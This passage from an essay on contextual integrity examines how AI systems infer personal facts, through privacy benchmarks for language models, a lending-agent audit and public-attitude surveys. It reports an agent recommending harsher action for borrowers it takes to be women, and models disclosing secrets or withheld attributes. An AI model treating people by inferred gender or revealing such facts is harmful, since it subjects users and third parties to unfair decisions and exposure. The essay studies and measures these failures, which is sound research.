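Darapaneni and colleagues generated records for 6,000 invented accounts and built in bias to show how an auditor could find it. The agent recommended harsh action for 36.9% of the borrowers it took to be women and 31.2% of those it took to be men. One group might have had worse repayment records, so the researchers also compared borrowers with similar risk scores. The gap was still 6 percentage points.

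The recommendation carries very little information about gender, though a defender of the causal definition of flow could say that it carries some, since the two are associated. If the agent had classified half the borrowers as women, a reviewer who knew only that it had recommended freezing an account could infer only about a 54% chance that it had classified the borrower as a woman. The borrower, however, may lose the use of an account, so whatever is wrong here has to do with how the borrower is treated rather than what the reviewer learns.

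In the invented records, the agent got the gender wrong for 902 accounts, and 314 of those received a harsh recommendation. Darapaneni and colleagues overcount by treating all 314 as harmed by a wrong inference. With a gap of only 6 points, the wrong label would have changed the recommendation for roughly 50 of the 902, some for better and some for worse. But they are right that an audit should look for people harmed this way. A comparison of actual men with actual women misses a man whom the agent treated harshly because it took him for a woman.

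The audit has a serious weakness, which they acknowledge. It takes the inferred gender from the agent's reasoning trace, so it works only if the agent writes the gender down. A model may respond to a borrower's name without naming a gender. Researchers can test for this by changing the name and checking whether the recommendation changes, much as Datta's test for proxies replaces one piece of information with another. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the existing tests for unnamed attributes as "probes, not proofs".

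### What recent authors call an inference

Darapaneni and colleagues call the agent's inference "an information flow" that the borrower "did not initiate" and could not have refused. But they don't identify a sender or recipient, and it is difficult to see how they could in this example, because the borrower gave the lender her name and the lender's own agent inferred the rest.

Their argument is about how information is used. The borrower gave her name to get a loan, and the norms under which she gave it did not include using it to classify her by sex. They also argue that, under India's data protection law, an unrequested inference of a protected attribute is processing for a purpose the person was never told about, though they say this position is untested. It could be correct even if no inference is ever a flow, so the argument does not depend on the word "flow".

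Al Ameen also assumes that inference involves a flow. He writes that contextual integrity explains the harm because "facts flow out of the context in which they were shared", and says that he measures the flow without judging its norms. But he defines his leakage rate as a property of the record alone, so a record could have a rate of 40% even if nobody had ever read it. Nissenbaum's definition of a flow requires another party to receive the information, so the rate does not measure flow in her sense.

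His distinction between reading and leaking is still useful to an account of flows, and such an account also needs a way to tell when information has reached someone.

In the Tech Policy Press essay, Ikenna Ogbogu is more cautious about the word. Discussing the hook-turn comment, Ogbogu claims that inference "disrupts both types of norms" in Nissenbaum's 2004 article, those on what is appropriate to share in a context and those on how the information may travel afterwards. Ogbogu's reason is that Reddit users don't expect to disclose sensitive facts to anyone who can analyse their posts. This shows that people may be surprised, but not that anyone broke a norm about sharing, since the complaint about traffic was appropriate to share. Ogbogu adds that users don't expect their posts to help train a model, which is an objection to how the posts are used.

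None of these three works argues that an inference satisfies Nissenbaum's definition of a flow. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that it does, as does Al Ameen, and Ogbogu's conclusion doesn't require it. The three works therefore give the subject-flow reading only weak support, although they show how naturally people describe an inference as a flow when it troubles them.

### What the tests score

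Several groups have built tests for language models based on contextual integrity. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, ConfAIde, which has four levels. In the first, the model judges how sensitive people would consider ten types of information. In the second, it judges whether 98 short descriptions of information use, such as a doctor collecting health information to make a diagnosis, would each meet people's expectations. The third has 270 stories in which someone must decide what to say about another person's secret. In the fourth, the model must summarise 20 meeting transcripts for everyone present, including a latecomer from whom the others are keeping something.

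The correlation between GPT-4's judgments and people's was 0.86 at the first level but only 0.10 at the third. In the third-level stories, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 22% of cases, and ChatGPT did so in 93%. In the meeting summaries, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time on average and ChatGPT 57%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The design is more relevant here, because the secret is always written into the story or transcript, so the model has to withhold it rather than infer it.

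One part of ConfAIde touches on inference. The researchers gave the model's reply to a second model and asked whose secret it was, to catch replies that identified the person. But the second model saw only the reply. In one story, Emma once gave blood to her friend Oliver, who had a rare disease, and must now comfort Jack, who has the same disease. If Emma says that she once helped someone with it, Jack may guess that she means Oliver because he knows them both, but the second model can't because it has no information about Oliver.

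Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticize ConfAIde for describing flows with only an information type, an actor and a use. Mireshghallah and colleagues took that template from a survey by Martin and Nissenbaum, who had simplified it on purpose and said that a full application of the theory would need all five parameters. Leaving out the sender matters especially for inference. "Your doctor collects information about your health" covers both a patient who describes her symptoms and a doctor who works out her condition from her shopping. A test that uses this wording can't show whether people or models judge the two differently.

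Seven of the nine other projects in their survey named all five parameters, but none carried out the weighing that forms the second step of Nissenbaum's evaluation. They used laws, survey answers or a rule of sharing only what a task requires instead. For inferred information, which often has no entrenched norm, the weighing is the step an analyst would need most.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied assistants with long-term memory. They gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 attributes each and asked them to carry out tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which uses the same test, gives the example of a bank loan application that mentions the user's medical history.

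Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* reprints the main results. Leading models disclosed up to 69% of the attributes they should have withheld. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model disclosed different attributes each time. Training can reduce these disclosures: in *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model disclosed about 26% after 48 tasks, while a version trained with a new method stayed below 5%.

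CIMemories also puts every attribute in the memory before the task begins. It would detect Nora's assistant putting her pregnancy in the email if "pregnant" were already in her profile, but it doesn't test whether the assistant would infer the pregnancy from nausea and coffee.

Microsoft's PrivacyChecker is a safeguard that lists the flows a message would create before an agent sends it, and assesses whether each is appropriate. It could stop an inferred pregnancy from appearing in an email, because it can check the words of the draft wherever the information came from. It could not detect the inference if the pregnancy affected only the price of a pram, because there would be no words about the pregnancy to check.

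Yang and colleagues come closest to testing inference. Their test, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases in which a sensitive fact follows from a user's whole history but not from any single conversation. In one case, a conversation explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule for people behind on their rent, held at a neighbourhood centre. Other conversations link the user's next payment to that schedule and give the payment date. Later, the user asks the assistant to write to the letting desk about changing a payment date. The assistant can do this without mentioning that the user is on the repayment schedule, but it may mention it anyway. As in Gavison's story about the priest, no single remark contains the damaging conclusion.

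The study tested six memory systems with the same small language model, which was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. Disclosure occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full conversations instead, and zero when it received no history.

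Disclosure depended partly on whether the records could be linked. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the shared names and codes that showed which records belonged together, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. A rule about information types would have treated both versions the same, because they contained the same sensitive words.

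The results need some caution because language models did the grading, without a systematic check by people, and the assistants met the test's own standard for completing the task in only 13.5% to 20.1% of cases. The facts can also be deduced from the records, so MemJoin doesn't measure guesses like the one from a hook turn to Melbourne, but it does score facts that the model had to put together for itself.

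Even MemJoin counts an inference only if the assistant states it. *BenchPreS* comes closer to testing silent influence, by checking whether a model wrongly applies a user's remembered preferences in messages to other people. The models that followed preferences most faithfully were also more likely to misapply them. However, the model is given these preferences, like the attributes in CIMemories, and doesn't have to infer them.

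| Test or audit | Where the personal fact comes from | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde | Stated in the story or transcript | The model reveals it |
| CIMemories | Stored in the user's profile | The model reveals it in the wrong task |
| MemJoin | Inferred from several conversations | The assistant states it unnecessarily |
| BenchPreS | Stored as a preference | The model applies it where it shouldn't |
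| Audit of the lending agent | Inferred from a name | It changes the recommendation |

Only the audit of the lending agent looks for an inferred attribute that affects a decision without appearing in it, and that audit used invented records with a planted bias. A test on a real assistant could use pairs of histories that differ in one clue. For example, one version of Nora could mention morning nausea and the other headaches, and both could ask for the price of the same flight. A different price would show that the nausea had an effect. It wouldn't show that the assistant had inferred a pregnancy, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with other clues that suggest a pregnancy but have little else in common.

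## 2016 to 2026: what people accept when a system infers things about them

The new-type reading is of little use to Nora or Target's customers unless people have norms for inferred information or could agree on some. Many of the norms in Nissenbaum's theory are unwritten, so researchers look for them by asking people what they find acceptable.

### Scenarios with interchangeable parts

Many privacy surveys ask people how sensitive they consider a kind of information, such as medical records. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, argue that such questions are ambiguous, because the answer depends on who gets the information and what they do with it. They instead used factorial vignettes, short scenarios that a computer generates by filling each slot in a template at random from a list. Each person rates a series of scenarios, and a statistical analysis shows how much each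 detail affected the ratings. People don't have to explain their judgments, which they often can't do accurately. Changing several details at once also makes it harder for them to give the answer that sounds most virtuous.

In the 2016 study, 569 people rated scenarios that varied who received information and how it was used. Both factors strongly affected whether a flow of supposedly sensitive information met people's expectations. Even respondents whom a standard questionnaire classified as "unconcerned" about privacy rated the scenarios, on average, as falling short of those expectations. This is good evidence that people share norms about information flows, but the study did not compare stated with inferred information.

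Martin and Nissenbaum's later study, *What Is It About Location?* (2020), comes closer to studying inference. A nationally representative sample of 1,500 people rated how "OK" it was for someone to acquire a person's location data and use it to work out whether the person had been at a certain place. The recipient might be a relative, an employer, the FBI or a data broker, and the data might come from a phone signal or a licence-plate reader. One version of the survey also varied how long the tracking lasted, from a few minutes to a year. Another added something the recipient could infer, such as a drinking problem from visits to a liquor store or a chronic illness from visits to a clinic.

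When the scenarios included an inference, the length of tracking no longer made a significant difference. Martin and Nissenbaum suggest that people may object to long tracking mainly because of what it reveals. If so, people judge location records partly by the norms for what someone could infer from them. This resembles the common-sense view Nissenbaum described in 2019, that the norms for information about pregnancy also cover vitamin purchases.

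The meaning of a location also mattered more than its precision. In a pilot study, people gave nearly the same ratings whether a scenario mentioned "GPS" or just "location", and were only slightly more tolerant when it mentioned only the city. The earlier finding that people reacted more strongly to named places than to coordinates came from a follow-up with 300 people.

The design can't show whether people object to an inference in itself. In every scenario, the recipient first acquires the data and then uses it, so a low rating could be an objection to the acquisition or to the use. The main study's scenarios were also about "a person", and in the pilot, people gave lower ratings when the scenario was about "you" (an average of −35, where negative means "not OK") than when it was about a person (−27).

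### Faces in advertising and hiring

Severin Engelmann, who later wrote about privacy nihilism with Nissenbaum, had asked people about inferences more directly in *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 3,745 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read about software that draws conclusions from portrait photographs. Half read that an advertising company used the software to choose product ads for social media users, and the other half read that an employer used it to help assess job applicants. Participants rated eight inferences from 1 (strongly agree that the inference is acceptable) to 7 (strongly disagree) and explained each rating in writing.

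The researchers split the participants further, into 24 groups, to check whether the wording mattered. Some rated whether an inference was "fair", others whether it was "reasonable", "appropriate" or one of three similar words, and half saw a dictionary definition. Neither the choice of word nor the definition made a significant difference, which suggests people had fairly settled views.

The setting made a large difference to how people judged some inferences. Higher ratings mean less acceptance, and the average rating for inferring skin colour was 2.88 in advertising and 4.19 in hiring. People were also less willing to accept inferences about gender, glasses and emotional expression in hiring. They rejected inferences about character in both settings. Likability, for example, averaged 5.04 in advertising and 5.16 in hiring. A related study, *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to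 Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2022), also found that the setting affected people's ratings, but their competence in AI did not.

These results partly support the new-type reading, because people apply different standards to the same inferred attribute in different contexts. But among people who rejected inferences about intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness or likability, nearly three-quarters wrote that AI can't tell such things from a face. They object to drawing the conclusion at all on such poor evidence. This objection is similar to Engelmann and Nissenbaum's complaint about conceptual overfitting, and it would apply even if nobody received the result.

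People who rejected inferences about the more visible attributes in hiring most often considered those attributes irrelevant to the job (51%), and another 21% expected harm such as discrimination. An applicant who sends a photograph knows that it shows their skin colour, so the employer already has that information. The complaint must be about how the employer uses it, and a restriction on use would address that more directly than a norm about flows.

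Engelmann and colleagues are uneasy about some of the reasons people gave for accepting inferences. In hiring, 55% of those who accepted an inference about character argued that the trait was relevant to the job. The researchers object that the purpose of an inference has no bearing on the evidence for it. That is right, since an employer's need to know whether someone is likable doesn't make it possible to tell from a photograph. But the purpose can still matter to whether an employer should try to find out something that the evidence does support, so a sound norm would have to cover both evidence and purpose.

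### ChatGPT users read about themselves

Nissenbaum (2019) wrote that her theory predicts unease when analysts derive previously unknown facts. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) tested people's reactions by showing 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own conversations.

Their tool, the Reflective Layer, uses up to 100 of a person's most recent conversations and up to four of the person's messages from each. A small model extracts factual observations from the messages. A stronger model combines related observations into statements about the user, each with a confidence percentage. It then merges duplicates and revises the percentages as further evidence supports or contradicts the statements. The user can trace each statement back to the messages behind it.

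In the researchers' example, a woman asks for help with a note requesting sick leave. The tool infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while sick, based on the observations that she woke with a fever again and can still send some work to a client that evening.

The tool also gives each inference a sensitivity score, here 84%. The model bases the score on the type of information, the social context, whether the user would expect the inference, and what harm disclosure could do. The researchers base this approach on contextual integrity, but only information type is among Nissenbaum's five parameters. The score doesn't account for the recipient, although *Measuring Privacy* had found ten years earlier that sensitivity depends heavily on who receives the information.

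The tool drew 7,395 inferences from 3,746 messages, about two per message. Each participant chose one that stood out in each of six categories: identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The tool then added the remaining inference with the highest sensitivity score in each category. This produced 215 ratings rather than 216, because one participant had only one inference about relationships. Because the tool picked about half of the rated inferences for their sensitivity, the average ratings don't describe a typical inference.

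### Which inferences people minded

Participants reported much more interest than distress, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. Their comfort with the system having made an inference averaged 3.97 on a five-point scale, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for 12 that were intrusive but expected. Nissenbaum holds that people commonly react with surprise or anger when someone breaks a norm, so surprise may be a sign that a norm exists. It may also just mean that people didn't know what a model could do. Monteiro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Synthia Wang and others, which found that users struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from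 their text.

Participants were more often uncomfortable with inferences they considered inaccurate (22 of 34) than with those they considered accurate (15 of 166). One participant had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had made a request once, and the tool inferred a habit from it.

Participants also objected to some accurate inferences. One, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to have information about family or emotional matters. Another objected to an inference from legal records that touched on gender identity, because the subject was sensitive in the current political climate. A third didn't want anyone to learn about unpublished research.

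Participants often judged an inference by why they had written the original message. One had brainstormed about acting for a course and disliked being described as interested in acting. People supply information for a task and expect the system to use it for that task. This expectation resembles a transmission principle, but it limits what the provider concludes from a message it was meant to receive.

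### Who uses the inference

Participants also rated three possible uses of each inference. Their comfort depended on the user as well as on the kind of information.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves later conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers choose relevant advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
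| Other companies' tools personalise actions taken for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

People were less comfortable with advertisers using an inference about their interests than with the platform using one about their relationships. A rule that restricted only sensitive types of information would therefore miss much of what they object to. Finding an inference useful made people more comfortable with the platform using it, but not with advertisers using it.

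Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with advertisers and other companies. Some feared that advertisers would exploit health problems or other weaknesses. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the recipient from that of the purpose. No question covered, for example, a platform that uses an inference to choose advertisements itself without sharing the inference with the advertiser.

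### The controls they asked for

Participants wanted to correct false inferences and to keep some accurate ones from spreading. They also wanted temporary information to expire, and objected when the system drew a lasting conclusion from a single remark. Several wanted the platform to request their permission before it shared anything with another company or a tool acted on an inference.

Monteiro and colleagues turn these wishes into separate controls for three stages. Users could accept or reject an inference when the system draws it. They could correct it, restrict it or let it expire while the system stores it. They could also approve each recipient and purpose before the system shares it. At every stage, they would see the messages the system based the inference on.

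Such controls would help Nora if her assistant showed her the note about a pregnancy before using it. But the tool produced an average of 411 inferences per participant from about 208 messages, and few people would review them all. The researchers acknowledge that constant requests for permission could burden people unreasonably. A default that stops inferences about relationships from leaving the platform would leave people less to review, but participants differed so much within each category that it would be too strict for some.

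### Drawing, keeping or passing on

In the 2026 study, people objected most clearly to other companies using an inference. Average comfort was 3.97 with the system making the inference and 3.75 with the platform using it, but below 2.6 for use by advertisers and by outside tools. This favours the new-type reading, because people readily judge inferred information by who would get it, and their judgments follow a pattern. The location study is consistent with this, since its respondents were most hostile to data brokers.

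Some evidence also supports the gap reading. In the study of faces, people rejected inferences for lack of evidence, no matter who used them. One ChatGPT user found a system that quietly changes how it talks to someone more intrusive than personalised advertisements, although the change involves no new recipient. The only evidence on storage comes from remarks in the interviews, because people were not asked how comfortable they were with the platform keeping an inference.

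None of the studies asked people whether they had sent the inferred information themselves, so they barely test the subject-flow reading. One participant reacted to an inference about her perseverance under strain with "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI", which is how someone would speak if the inference were a disclosure. Others distinguished what they had typed from what the system inferred from it. The participant who pasted in a job description had sent the platform text about a vacancy, and would be unlikely to call that a disclosure about themselves.

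The 18 participants can't establish a norm for everyone. They were Americans aged 18 to 54 with a high average familiarity with AI, and 15 of them used language models every day. People who strongly object to such inferences probably wouldn't have volunteered to upload their conversations. The participants also saw what the researchers' tool could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers or keeps.

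A more important limit is that every inference was about the person reading it. Participants did not rate what a colleague like Owen might learn by pasting their messages into his own assistant, or what an employer might infer from their old posts. The location and face studies covered employers only in imagined scenarios, and people may react differently when a real employer has turned them down.

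### From expected to legitimate

Even a large and representative survey would show only what people expect or prefer. Contextual integrity also requires judging whether an expectation deserves to prevail. Martin and Nissenbaum explicitly set this question of legitimacy aside in the location study. They asked whether a practice was "OK" rather than whether respondents would like it, to get closer to perceived norms. But a perceived norm can still be unjust. In the face study, a few participants thought some jobs suited one gender better, and an employer couldn't justify a hiring policy by citing their views.

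Comfort is an unreliable guide to legitimacy because companies can influence it. ChatGPT users were less troubled by an intrusive inference if they had expected it. If that pattern holds more widely, a provider could make people more comfortable by drawing such inferences openly until people came to expect them. That would be more honest than drawing them in secret, but a lender that openly inferred its borrowers' gender and treated women more harshly would still be unfair to them.
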